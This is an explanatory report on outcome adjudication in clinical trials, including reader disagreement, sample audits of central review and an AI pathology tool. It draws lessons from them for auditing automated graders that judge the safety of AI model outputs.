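Experts also disagree when they have the same evidence. PRECIOUS, a European stroke trial, recorded interviews with patients 90 days after stroke, and three trained reviewers scored each recording on a six-step disability scale. Sluis, de Jonge and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale*, report that the reviewers all gave the same score for 54.9% of 1,117 patients and gave three different scores for 3.8%.

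### Telling error from disagreement

A disagreement between readers does not show who was wrong, or whether anyone was. Goldmacher and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish a reader's mistake from two reasonable readings of the same scan. Two competent radiologists may choose different tumours to measure, or may measure the same tumour's growth as 19% and 21% when the threshold is 20%.

The companies that run central review in cancer trials look for unreliable readers by having radiologists reread scans after a delay, which doesn't require a second person's opinion. A radiologist who calls the same scans "progression" in March and "no progression" in June must have been wrong once, if the case has a right answer. The companies also track how often each reader's cases need a third reader, and how often the third reader agrees with that reader. If one radiologist disagrees with partners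 on 30% of cases when colleagues average 20%, and the third reader supports that radiologist in only a quarter of those disputes, the company would probably review the disputed cases and retrain the radiologist.

Re-reading old scans will not expose a radiologist who misapplies a rule the same way every time. The third reader comes from the same small pool, usually four to ten people with the same training, and may share the misunderstanding. Sponsors may not see the results of these checks. In the pembrolizumab trials, Merck received only the final verdicts, so Goldmacher and colleagues could not report how often the central readers disagreed.

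Some trials never ask reviewers to judge the same event twice. POINT tested whether adding clopidogrel to aspirin prevents further strokes and heart attacks after a minor stroke or a brief loss of blood flow to the brain. The trial's committee judged 467 events but never received any of them a second time, so nobody knows how consistent its members were (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results*).

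Disagreement between two panels sets a minimum for their combined error rate, even when the right answers are unknown. When the panels give opposite yes/no verdicts on a case, one of them is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least the share of cases on which they disagree. The two committees in TECOS disagreed on 17% of possible heart failure hospitalisations, so at least one had an error rate of about 9% or more. This assumes that every case had one correct answer under the definition. The true error rates could be much higher if the committees often made the same mistakes.

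Patients' later outcomes can provide independent evidence of whether a committee was right to reject an event. In PARADIGM-HF, the largest of the heart failure trials compared by Wandel and colleagues, there were 17.1 deaths per 100 patient-years after hospitalisations the committee had confirmed, 16.6 after those it had rejected, and 6.4 among patients with no reported hospitalisation. Most of the other trials had the same pattern. The exception was ASTRONAUT, with 36.2 deaths per 100 patient-years after confirmed events and 22.0 after rejected ones, but only 18 patients in the rejected group died. As in PARAGON-HF, the overall pattern suggests, but does not prove, that the committees rejected many real events.

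### What an imperfect reference label does to a grader's score

The ENOS analysis treated the adjudicator's diagnosis as the gold standard. But only one adjudicator reviewed each event, with access to the investigator's report, and the adjudicators called their own diagnosis definite for only 76% of events. Some of the investigators' diagnoses that were counted as errors were therefore probably right.

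The same happens to a grader measured against fallible human labels. In the invented evaluation from earlier sections, 100 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose the panel supplying the reference labels catches 90% of the unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. The panel labels 108 outputs unsafe, 90 of them correctly. The grader's apparent accuracy depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the panel.

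| Reference labels | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80% | 95% | 0.68 |
| Imperfect, errors unrelated to the grader's | 68% | 94% | 0.58 |
| Imperfect, grader repeats all the panel's errors | 91% | 97% | 0.82 |

The grader is identical in all three rows. When its errors are unrelated to the panel's, it looks worse than it is, mainly because the panel labeled 18 safe outputs "unsafe" and the grader correctly left almost all of them unflagged. It looks much better than it is when the two share errors, which is likely if confident-sounding nonsense fools them both or if the panel has seen the grader's verdict.

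This problem is far worse when failures are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are unsafe, the same panel flags about 9 of them along with 20 safe ones. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the panel's, its apparent sensitivity drops to 28%, and even a perfect grader would score only 31%. A team that saw these figures might replace a good grader because the panel had wrongly flagged 2% of the safe outputs.

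Rogan-Gladen and PPI++ have the same problem, because they move the grader's rate towards the panel's 2.9% when the true rate is 1%. For a model that rarely fails, the labellers' false alarms are probably the first thing to check. Having other people re-read every output that the panel called unsafe would remove most of these false alarms with little extra work.

### The case against routine adjudication

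Most trials find similar treatment effects whether onsite assessors or a central committee classifies the events. The Cochrane review *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* covered 47 trials, with 275,078 patients, in which both groups had judged the same subjective outcome. The pooled ratio of the onsite assessors' odds ratio to the committee's was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04).

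In POINT, a typical example, the hazard ratio for a major event with clopidogrel was 0.75 by the committee's verdicts and 0.76 by the investigators', with a P value of 0.02 for both. The committee and the investigators agreed on 90.7% of these events, and their disagreements were split almost equally between the two arms. The committee counted 8 fewer patients than the investigators' 129 in the clopidogrel arm and 10 fewer than their 170 in the aspirin arm.

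Trial results can stay nearly the same even with much more disagreement than that. In a British trial of aspirin and fish-oil supplements, described in *Comparison of the Accuracy and Completeness of Records of Serious Vascular Events*, patients reported their own events by post. Adjudicators confirmed only 73.5% of the reported heart attacks and 76.0% of the strokes. The relative risk of a serious vascular event on aspirin was 0.90 before adjudication and 0.88 after it.

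Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery (2022), in *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, reviewed 12 studies of adjudication and found no trial whose result would have changed without it. Pooling 14 trials of stroke prevention gave a ratio of treatment effects of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10). In the nine trials with cost estimates, adjudication cost from about £2,700 to £136,000 per trial, and an average of about £2,300 for each verdict it changed.

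In the heart failure trials, the two sets of hazard ratios agreed well for the combined outcome of cardiovascular death or hospitalisation, where one explained 79% of the variation in the other. For hospitalisation alone the figure was 57%, with a very wide interval. Wandel and colleagues also found that the investigators' extra hospitalisations reduced the variance of the estimates by a median of 24%. This is weaker support for the investigators than it sounds, because counting more events nearly always lowers the variance, even when some of the events are false and dilute the treatment effect.

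Much of this stability follows from the attenuation formula in an earlier section, since equal error rates do not create a difference between arms. Godolphin and colleagues report a simulation of a 5,000-patient trial in which 20% of patients had an event and treatment reduced the risk by 18%. Assessors had to misclassify 64.9% of events at random before the result was no longer statistically significant.

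That figure is reassuring only if it applies to both missed events and false alarms, and it probably does not. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, missing about 64% of the events in each arm, with no false alarms, would make such a trial's result borderline significant, so the simulation seems to cover only missed events. If assessors missed 18% of events and also wrongly counted 18% of non-events, the result would already be borderline.

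### Where adjudication has mattered

The average of 1.00 in the Cochrane review combines trials with different safeguards.

| Onsite assessors | How cases reached the committee | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Any route | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Not blinded | Found independently of the onsite assessors | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Not blinded | Reported by the onsite assessors | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

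The review reports a significant difference between the three groups (P = 0.03), but a rough test from the published intervals gives a P value of about 0.16. The middle row contains only two trials. Its result is consistent with unblinded doctors exaggerating a benefit and a committee that finds cases independently correcting them, but neither unblinded group has an interval that excludes 1. The safest reading is that the reassurance comes from the 35 blinded trials and that there is too little evidence to extend it to unblinded ones.

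Much more data is available for open cancer trials, where the bias looks real but small. In *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, Funada, Luo and colleagues (2023) found that local investigators' hazard ratios for progression were on average 0.95 times those of central reviewers (0.91 to 0.98), which slightly exaggerates the benefit. They found no such difference for tumour response. In *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma*, Eljilany, Jafari and colleagues (2026) found a gap of 8% in the same direction across 12 trials, and the choice of assessor changed whether one trial's result was statistically significant. They warn against calling the whole gap bias, since central reviewers often use different rules for confirming progression and for patients who leave the trial early. Their data support the warning, because the gap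 was larger in double-blind trials than in open ones.

Both sets of trials may also be unrepresentative. Of the cancer trials that had used both kinds of assessor, Funada and colleagues could obtain both results for only 62% on progression and 54% on response. The stroke review had data from 15 trials, but 74 others that might have qualified did not provide enough information. A sponsor whose two results disagreed would have some reason to publish only one.

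Some comparisons could hardly have shown a difference. PRECIOUS gave similar results with local and central scores, but none of its three treatments worked, and Sluis and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral trial cannot show whether adjudication makes a treatment effect clearer. In POINT and ENOS, reviewers read the investigator's account before confirming or rejecting the diagnosis. If that account swayed them, as a visible verdict sways human labellers and AI graders, they would agree with investigators more often than independent reviewers would. Investigators may also have worked more carefully because they knew a committee would check them, which Godolphin and colleagues call a "policing effect". Comparing the two sets of verdicts after the trial cannot show how carefully investigators would have worked without a committee.

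The results of a few trials depended on who classified the events. In PURSUIT, the apparent benefit of eptifibatide was half as large under the committee's verdicts as under the investigators'. PARAGON-HF met its target under the investigators' verdicts but narrowly missed it under the committee's. In ENOS, the overall safety result did not change, but the results for some individual harms did. Investigators, who knew which patients had the patch, recorded recurrent strokes in 57 patients with it and 32 without (P = 0.007), while the blinded adjudicators recorded 47 and 35 (P = 0.17). For strokes that had spread, the difference grew instead, from 50 and 37 under the investigators (P = 0.15) to 59 and 37 under the adjudicators (P = 0.021). Either change could be chance, because the trial tested many kinds of harm and had few events in each, but a reader interested in either of these harms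 would have drawn a different conclusion from each set of labels.

The most disputed case is PLATO, which compared two drugs that prevent blood clots, ticagrelor and clopidogrel, in 18,624 patients. The published hazard ratio was 0.84 in favour of ticagrelor. After a legal complaint, Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025) obtained the trial's adjudication records from the FDA and analysed them in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*. The committee and the sites disagreed on 211 (11%) of the 1,878 main-outcome events, close to the rate in POINT. But 139 of those disagreements favoured ticagrelor and 72 favoured clopidogrel, a net shift of 67 events.

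The arms had 864 and 1,014 events, a gap of 150. If each difference moved that gap by one event, the sites' verdicts would have given a gap of about 83, roughly at the edge of statistical significance. This fits the team's statement that ticagrelor's benefit was not significant based on the sites' reports.

The paper needs careful reading because it was written by critics of the trial, including Thomas Marciniak, the former FDA official who also objected to RECORD, and because some of its statistics cannot be right. For example, it reports a hazard ratio of 2.31 that falls outside its own interval of 2.79 to 43.94. The paper puts the odds of so lopsided a split arising by chance at 1 in 485 trillion. A simple coin-toss calculation gives about 1 in 200,000, which is still too small to attribute to chance. If one drug truly reduced events by 16%, an accurate committee would be expected to add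 somewhat more missed events to the other arm, but the split would be about 54 to 46, not the observed 66 to 34.

BMJ Group's *Investigation raises new concerns over landmark trial* describes a separate inquiry by the journal's editor Peter Doshi, which found problems in PLATO's data reporting. The evidence shows that 11% discordance can change the result of one trial but not another, depending on whether the disagreements favor the same treatment. It does not prove that the committee knew who was taking which drug.

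### Does the reassurance apply to AI evaluations?

The trials whose results did not change after adjudication had randomised their patients, and most had blinded the assessors. They also compared two arms, so errors that affected both arms similarly could cancel out. Many safety evaluations compare a single failure rate with a threshold, so they have no second arm to cancel the errors.

*Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* reports that the single central assessor in a Dutch stroke trial gave patients a worse disability score than the committee in 7.2% of cases and a better one in 3.4%. This tendency towards worse scores was similar in both arms and did not alter the estimated treatment effect. However, it would have made any estimate of how many patients recovered too low.

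Early cancer trials often have no comparison group and report only the share of patients whose tumours shrank, which is similar to reporting a single failure rate. Goldmacher and colleagues cite reviews finding that sites tend to overestimate this share in these trials. In randomised trials, however, the same kind of scan reading produces nearly identical hazard ratios.

Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 0.8% of its outputs are unsafe. The true rate is 1%, and the grader never flags a safe output but misses a third of unsafe ones, so it reports 0.67% and the model passes. A trial whose assessors missed a third of heart attacks in both arms would still get the right relative risk. The unchanged results of 47 trials therefore don't support relying on this grader for the release decision.

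A comparison between two models looks more like a trial, but it lacks the feature that makes equal errors plausible. Running both models on the same prompts makes the tasks comparable, much as randomisation makes patients comparable, but not the replies, because each model writes the text that the grader judges. Hiding the model's name, the usual form of blinding, does not remove differences in style, which changed graders' accuracy in the experiments by Eiras and colleagues.

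Comparing models is therefore more like an unblinded trial, where small unequal errors can change the result. In simulations based on five stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues found that misclassifying about 2% to 6% of participants in a way that favoured one arm was enough to do so. In AI evaluations, even fewer errors can be enough. If two models each answer 1,000 prompts and produce 100 and 140 unsafe outputs, the difference is clearly significant, but it stops being significant if the grader misses 13 of the second model's unsafe outputs and none of the first's. Those 13 outputs are 1.3% of the second model's replies, so a validation sample of 200 of those replies would be expected to include only two or three of them.

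The trial evidence applies best when the outputs being compared differ little in style, such as those from a model before and after a minor update. Even then, a change meant to reduce harm may also change how the model refuses. Evaluators can test whether the grader alters a comparison as the Cochrane review did, by calculating the result twice on a labelled sample, once from the grader's verdicts and once from people's. The ratio of the two results would usually be imprecise for a single comparison, but ratios from many evaluations would show whether graders affect comparisons between models as little as site investigators usually affect comparisons between drugs.

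## Auditing a grader by random sample

Statisticians who work on cancer trials have studied how many cases a second set of readers must check before the first set can be trusted. They propose that central reviewers audit a random sample of cases against a limit fixed in advance. If the audit result exceeds the limit, the central reviewers read every case.

The outcome in question is progression-free survival, the time from joining a trial until the cancer grows or the patient dies. In an open trial, a site doctor might call progression early for a patient on the old drug or late for one on the new drug, and either habit makes the new drug look better. The usual protection was to have central radiologists read every patient's scans, which is expensive and has a flaw of its own. Amit, Bushnell and colleagues (2009), in *Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoint*, explain that patients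 normally stop having trial scans once the site calls progression. If the central readers disagree with that call, they have no later scans to read and must stop counting the patient, who is probably closer to progression than the patients still being followed. The central result can therefore be biased too. (AI evaluators are luckier here, because a saved transcript doesn't end when the grader flags it.)

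### How the cancer audit works

1. The trial's statisticians choose a sample size, a measure of bias and a limit.
2. Sites send their scans to a central store, and staff draw a random sample of patients from both arms.
3. Radiologists who don't know the treatment read the sampled scans.
4. The statisticians compare the site and central verdicts separately in each arm.
5. If the arms differ by more than the limit, the radiologists read every patient's scans. Otherwise the site result stands.

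The comparison between arms matters more than the overall level of disagreement. *Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoints* (Sargent, 2009) introduced a panel at which Ohad Amit of GlaxoSmithKline and Lori Dodd of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases each proposed an audit method. One of their examples was E2100, a breast cancer trial in which the site and central verdicts differed for 36% of patients. Two central readers differed almost as often, for 34%. Yet the hazard ratio, which compares how fast patients in the two arms progress or die, was 0.42 using the sites' verdicts and 0.48 using the central ones.

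The panel also presented data from other trials. Across 11 of them, the overall level of disagreement correlated only weakly with how far the two hazard ratios diverged (0.26). Across 12, the difference between arms in one kind of disagreement correlated much more strongly with that divergence (−0.68). Consistent with this, Goldmacher and colleagues later found nearly identical rates of disagreement about progression in double-blind trials (17.6%) and open-label ones (17.8%), so a high rate of disagreement on its own is poor evidence of bias.

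### Amit's discrepancy rates and Dodd's hazard ratio

Amit's method uses two rates, calculated for each arm. In their usual form they are

early discrepancy rate = progressions the site called earlier than the centre, or that the centre never called / all progressions the site called

late discrepancy rate = progressions the site called later than the centre, or never called / all disagreements about progression

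Suppose the sample includes 40 site-called progressions in each arm. The central readers think the site called progression early in 24 of the control arm cases (60%) and 16 of the experimental arm cases (40%). The difference of 20 percentage points exceeds Amit's suggested limit of 10, so the central readers would then read every scan.

With 80 progressions in the sample, Amit calculated that the audit would detect a 20-point difference about 82% of the time and would correctly pass an unbiased trial about as often. A normal approximation for 40 progressions per arm gives almost the same figures. The audit would therefore miss nearly one in five trials with a 20-point difference and send nearly one in five unbiased trials to an unnecessary full review. The late rate performs similarly but requires about 160 patients.

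Dodd's method estimates the hazard ratio that a full central review would have given. It works with logarithms of the hazard ratios, and in outline the estimate is

central result in the sample + w × (site result in all patients − site result in the sample)

PPI++ later used this form for AI graders. The weight w is larger when the site and central results are more strongly correlated. In an invented example, the central hazard ratio is 0.45 in the sample, and the sites' hazard ratio is 0.38 in the sample but 0.42 in the whole trial. The sites' results made the drug look better in the sample than in the whole trial, so with w = 0.5 the estimate rises from 0.45 to 0.47.

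Dodd and co-workers tested this on E2100 by drawing 1,000 random audits from its complete central review. The table shows how often an audit would have supported each conclusion.

| Conclusion | 20% of patients read | 50% of patients read |
|---|---|---|
| The drug has some effect | 89% | 100% |
| It delays progression by at least 1 month | 74% | 99.9% |
| It delays progression by at least 2 months | 50% | 91% |

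E2100's drug had a large effect, which makes auditing easy. A sample audit saves the least work when the result is close, which is also when people most want one. *An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error* (2013) applied the method to five trials. One with 722 participants and a hazard ratio of 0.48 needed central readings for an average of 28% of the data. The other four, with hazard ratios from 0.55 to 0.77, needed 57% to 100%.

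*Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology* (Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different measure, the central hazard ratio divided by the site hazard ratio, and a full review if the sample suggests that this quotient is too far from 1. For E2100 the quotient is 0.48/0.42, or 1.14. *Testing of Evaluation Bias for Progression Free Survival Endpoint* (Sun, Wu and Sargent, 2016) proposes an index of the pattern of disagreement, with a formal test of whether the bias is acceptable.

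### The FDA's test and its advisers' verdict

Zhang and co-authors at the FDA tried both Amit's and Dodd's methods on past trials. According to Dodd's *Use of blinded independent central review of PFS in definitive trials*, they used 26 randomised trials that companies had submitted for drug approval, and the results showed that sample audits were feasible. But in a trial of carcinoid tumours, comparing discrepancy rates repeatedly failed to find a bias that it should have found. A general weakness of these rates is that they count every early call the same, whether it was six weeks or six months early, but it is unclear whether this explains the failure in the carcinoid trial.

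The FDA put the idea to its cancer drug advisers on 24 July 2012 (FDA, *Advisory Committees*, 2012). In its Federal Register notice (2012), the FDA asked them to consider auditing a pre-specified subgroup of patients instead of reviewing every assessment, and excluded blood cancers. According to Dodd, all the members agreed that an audit should be considered, but they advised against abandoning central review and thought the methods were not "ripe" enough to recommend one. Pink Sheet's *ODAC Backs Random Sample Audits Of Progression Events* reports that they also wanted the FDA to remain free to require full review for some tumour types and study sizes.

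The advisers also valued the threat of a full review, for much the same reason as the "policing effect" in stroke trials. This part of the argument applies to AI only indirectly, because an audit may discourage a developer from choosing a lenient grader but can't make the grader itself more careful.

### INTEGRATE and TECOS

INTEGRATE was a double-blind trial of the drug regorafenib in advanced cancer of the stomach and oesophagus. Its researchers worried that side effects such as rashes would reveal who was taking the drug. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes in the AGITG INTEGRATE* (Sjoquist, Martin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the site and central reviewers disagreed about 8 of 147 patients (5.4%). The hazard ratio was 0.39 using the sites' dates and 0.40 using the central reviewers' dates.

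The 5.4% figure came from a review of every patient's written scan reports and measurements, and the reviewers looked at images only when questions to the site had not settled a case. Independent radiologists read the actual scans for only 20 patients. This was not a random sample, because 18 of them were the first participants at their sites, and the sites knew from the start that they would have to send in those patients' images. The first radiologist disagreed with the site in 8 of the 20 cases, which then went to a second radiologist. Most of the disagreements disappeared once the radiologists learned which tumours the site had measured. Some radiologists had measured different tumours from the site, but telling a reviewer what the site did also weakens the check. An auditor who reads only an AI grader's summary of a long transcript would probably miss disagreements in the same way.

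Sjoquist and colleagues then simulated 10,000 trials of 150 patients for each of several error rates. To imitate bias, they moved the date of progression four weeks later for some patients on the drug and four weeks earlier for the same share of patients on placebo. Four weeks was a large error, equal to the median time to progression on placebo.

| True hazard ratio | 5% of patients affected | 10% affected | 20% affected |
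|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Biased errors in a fifth of patients made a modest drug (hazard ratio 0.75) look like a good one (0.60). When the errors were random in direction and unrelated to treatment, they mainly reduced the chance of detecting the effect, from 84% to 76% for a true hazard ratio of 0.60.

In TECOS, a diabetes trial, a second committee reviewed the heart failure verdicts and some of the verdicts on the main outcome: cardiovascular death, heart attack, stroke or hospital admission for unstable angina. For the main outcome, at the FDA's prompting, the second committee judged every event that the first had rejected and a random sample of about 10% of those the first had accepted. *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)* reports a hazard ratio of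 0.99 for the main outcome, compared with 0.98 originally.

The number of events changed much more than the hazard ratio. The final analysis included 2,310 accepted events, of which 1,690 were accepted by the first committee and not reviewed again. If those 1,690 were about nine-tenths of the first committee's acceptances, the random sample contained the remaining tenth, about 190 events. The second committee accepted the other 620 events in the final analysis, so the first committee must have rejected or never seen at least about 430 of them. The share of patients with a main outcome rose from 9.6% to about 10.5%.

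Part of this rise may come from the design, which could restore any wrongly rejected event but could remove a wrongly accepted one only if it fell in the 10% sample. The article's main text doesn't say how many of the sampled acceptances the second committee overturned. If the rate was the same as for heart failure (14.7%), a second review of all 1,690 would have overturned roughly 250. This hardly matters for a blinded comparison of two arms, but it would for a single failure rate. An AI evaluator who samples flagged outputs should use the sample to estimate the false alarms among all of them, instead of correcting only those found in the sample.

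### An audit for two models

Amit's 10-point limit does not transfer well to AI graders. The nearest equivalent of the early discrepancy rate is the share of flags that are false, which rises as a model gets safer. For the invented grader from earlier sections, this share is 36% for a model that fails on 10% of prompts and 54% for one that fails on 5%. The 18-point difference would trigger a full human review because one model was safer.

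It makes more sense to follow Dodd and Stone and ask how far the human labels move the result itself. Consider two models that each answer the same 5,000 prompts. Before anyone labels an output, the evaluators write down this plan:

1. Draw 100 flagged and 300 unflagged outputs at random from each model.
2. Remove the models' names and the grader's verdicts, and shuffle all 800 outputs together.
3. Have two people label each output separately, with a third settling disagreements and re-reading every apparent miss.
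4. Estimate each model's failure rate, weighting the flagged and unflagged samples by the size of their groups.
5. If the gap between the models differs from the grader's gap by more than 1.5 percentage points, have people read all 10,000 outputs.

The evaluators considered a 3-point error in the gap serious and, like Amit, set the limit at half of that, or 1.5 points. With samples of this size and error rates like those in the table below, the audit would detect a 3-point error about 90% of the time. It would send a grader with equal error rates on two similar models to full review about 7% of the time. A 2-point error would trigger full review only about two-thirds of the time, so evaluators who care about smaller gaps need more labels.

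| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 400 (8.0%) | 350 (7.0%) |
| Unsafe among 100 flagged outputs read | 80 | 84 |
| Unsafe among 300 unflagged outputs read | 3 | 12 |
| Estimated false alarms | 80 | 56 |
| Estimated misses | 46 | 186 |
| Estimated failure rate | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 87% | 61% |

The grader scored model B as 1 point safer, but B is 2.3 points less safe by the human labels. The gap moved by 3.3 points, so the plan requires a full review.

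Publishing the 2.3 points is no substitute for that review, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 4.6. The sample therefore can't establish that B is worse, although it gives good reason to distrust the grader's ranking. Amit likewise states in the slides that the audit is not meant to re-estimate the treatment effect.

This grader would have passed an audit of the flagged outputs alone. The share of false flags was 20% for A and 16% for B, a small difference in B's favour. Amit offers trial statisticians a similar choice between sampling only the progressions that sites called and sampling patients. Sampling only the called progressions takes fewer readings but limits what they can measure.

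The audit takes about 1,600 readings plus the third reader's, and a full double review would take 20,000. At two minutes a reading, the audit takes around 55 hours and the full review would take nearly 670. A developer with millions of outputs cannot read them all, so the plan needs a different last step. The evaluators could enlarge the samples until the interval is narrow enough to support a ranking, and publish no ranking before then. Reading 1,200 unflagged outputs per model instead of 300 would cut the margin of error here from 2.3 points to about 1.2. Whichever step the evaluators choose, they should commit to it before seeing which model does better in the audit.

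### How many labels an audit needs

Reviewers can check some claims without comparing models. If they read 299 randomly chosen unflagged outputs and find none unsafe, they can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of unflagged outputs are unsafe. If the share were higher, the chance of finding none in the sample would be below 5% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495).

A good grader can easily fail this test. If its true miss share is 0.5%, reviewers will find at least one miss 78% of the time. A rule that allows one miss needs 473 outputs for the same assurance.

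A grader can also miss most unsafe outputs even when reviewers find no misses in a random sample. Suppose a grader correctly flags 20 unsafe outputs among 5,000 from a fairly safe model, and reviewers check a random 299 of the rest and find none unsafe. Up to 1% of the unflagged outputs, or about 50, could still be unsafe, so the grader's sensitivity could be as low as 20/70, or 29%.

To compare sensitivity between models directly, reviewers need a random selection of each model's confirmed unsafe outputs, both caught and missed. Distinguishing 90% sensitivity from 70% with 80% power takes about 62 such outputs per model, by the standard formula for two proportions at the 5% significance level. The audit above found 83 unsafe outputs from model A and 96 from model B, but most were included because the grader had flagged them. Its sensitivity estimates depend on the 3 misses for A and 12 for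 B, and the resulting ranges (roughly 71% to 97% for A and 48% to 75% for B) overlap slightly. Finding 62 unsafe outputs by simple random sampling would take about 850 labels for A and 650 for B.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives formulas for the more common problem of estimating a single rate from a few human ratings and many model ratings. Evaluators first work out how many human ratings they would need with no grader, which Kim calls n\*. If the grader rates N outputs and explains a share R² of the variation in human ratings, the number of human ratings that gives the same precision is

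n = N × (1 − R²) / (N/n\* − R²)

In Kim's example, n\* is 200 and R² is 0.7. With 2,000 model ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. More model ratings help less and less, because the number of human ratings needed, n, can never fall below n\* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here.

The invented grader has an R² of about 0.46 when 10% of outputs are unsafe. To match the precision of 400 human labels alone, evaluators would need 265 human labels if the grader scored 1,000 outputs, or 220 if it scored 10,000. If only 1% of outputs are unsafe, the same grader's R² drops to about 0.10, and automated grading could not reduce the number of human labels needed by more than about a tenth, however many outputs it scored.

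Kim also shows how to divide the labels when the grader is better at some kinds of output than others. Evaluators need the fewest labels when they label each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the square root of 1 − R². For two groups of 500, with R² of 0.8 and 0.3, they need 33 and 61 labels, or 94 in total. Another valid plan that takes most of its labels from the group the grader already handles well needs 195. The gain over sampling both groups at the same rate is much smaller, at most about 13% in Kim's examples, so evaluators who don't know where their grader is weak lose little by doing that.

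The formulas need an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot overestimates R², the evaluators will collect too few human labels, so Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value. Kim also treats one person's rating as the truth, which is hard to accept for safety labels because expert reviewers disagree about them. Double review costs more per label but makes the assumption easier to accept.

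### When to audit again

An audit covers one grader, with one prompt, judging particular models under particular attacks. There seems to be no accepted rule for how long its results stay valid, but a change in any of these is a good reason to check again.

| Change | Why the old error rates may be wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New grader version | It may read the same text differently | Run it on outputs people have already labelled |
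| New grading prompt or cut-off | It may move borderline cases | The same, with new human labels if the definition changed |
| New model under test | It may refuse or comply in another style | Draw and label new samples from that model |
| New attack type | It may produce replies the grader has rarely seen | Draw and label new samples from that attack |

The first two checks take little work because human labels for saved outputs remain valid as long as the definition of "unsafe" stays the same. Evaluators can run a new grader on all 800 audited outputs in minutes. They should withhold some labelled outputs from whoever writes the grading prompt, since a prompt adjusted to fit those 800 will perform better on them than on new outputs. If a provider can update a commercial grader without notice, evaluators will catch the larger changes by running it on a fixed set of labelled outputs before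 each evaluation.

Auditing a grader on a new model or attack takes more work, because old labels can't show how the grader handles text written after people made them. A team hurrying to release a model will most want to skip this check, but the style experiments described earlier suggest that it is the riskiest one to skip. In those experiments, one classifier missed three times as many unsafe replies when they were written as stories.

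Between audits, evaluators can watch for warning signs, such as a sudden change in the share of outputs flagged or a rise in disagreement between human reviewers. Cancer trials monitor their readers in a similar way, and *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials* (Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues, 2021) offers benchmarks for reader disagreement that are meant to help trigger corrective action. A routine sample of 50 unflagged outputs has an 87% chance of including at least one miss if misses have risen to 4% of unflagged outputs, but only a 39% chance if they make up 1%.

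### What a sample cannot show

Random samples are nearly useless for very rare harms. If one unflagged output in 10,000 contains working instructions for a serious attack, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including one. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read 29,956 unflagged outputs and find no such instructions. A model that answers a million requests a day at that rate would produce about 100 such outputs daily. Evaluators who worry about a particular catastrophic harm have to search for it, using triggers like those described earlier or experts who try to provoke it. Such a search can find cases that a sample would miss, but it can't show how common they are.

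Reviewers of a random sample can also overlook the reason for a grader's errors. If all of a grader's misses come from one kind of request that makes up 1% of the prompts, a sample of 300 will include about three such requests. Reviewers may record three misses without noticing what they have in common, and an attacker who does notice can send only requests of that kind. The miss rate measured on the evaluation's prompts would then be far lower than the miss rate on the attacker's prompts.

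## Automated graders already used in clinical trials

Some trials already use software for part of the judging, and medicines regulators have examined one such tool in detail. PathAI's AIM-NASH scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and inflames it. Doctors used to call the disease NASH, and PathAI (2025) now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified it in February 2025, and the US FDA followed in December. Both agencies describe it as their first qualification of an AI tool for drug development. EMA qualification means the agency can accept the tool's results as scientifically valid in later drug applications.

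MASH trials use liver biopsies to choose patients and to see whether the drug worked. A pathologist examines slices of the tissue and scores fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3), ballooning (swollen liver cells, 0 to 2), and fibrosis (scarring, 0 to 4). Expert pathologists often disagree, especially about inflammation and ballooning, so many trials have two of them read each biopsy and a third settle disagreements.

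### A narrow context of use

Regulators qualify a tool for a "context of use", which specifies who may use it, on what material and for which decisions. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) allows a single central pathologist to use AIM-NASH as an aid when enrolling patients and judging outcomes in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials. The pathologist must check that the sample is usable, look for other abnormalities, and accept or reject each of the tool's four scores. Trials must scan the slides with the only scanner model the EMA accepted as validated. Fierce Biotech noted that the FDA had not cleared AIM-NASH for diagnosis outside trials when it qualified the tool.

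A similar statement for a safety grader might limit its use to single English replies from two named models under three named attacks. That would rule out many of the ways evaluators use graders now.

### Comparing the tool with a panel

PathAI's main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. For the reference label, two expert pathologists scored each biopsy, and a third broke ties without knowing that the first two had disagreed. Eight pathologists also read the biopsies without the tool, with at least three reading each biopsy, and six read them with the tool, with one reading each biopsy.

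PathAI used weighted kappa to measure how well pathologists with the tool and unaided pathologists each agreed with the reference label. To rule out the aided group's kappa being lower by 0.1 or more, the 95% interval for the difference (aided minus unaided) had to stay above −0.1. PathAI chose this margin because people commonly describe kappas in bands 0.2 wide, such as "moderate" or "strong", and because agreement between pairs of its own experts had varied by about that much.

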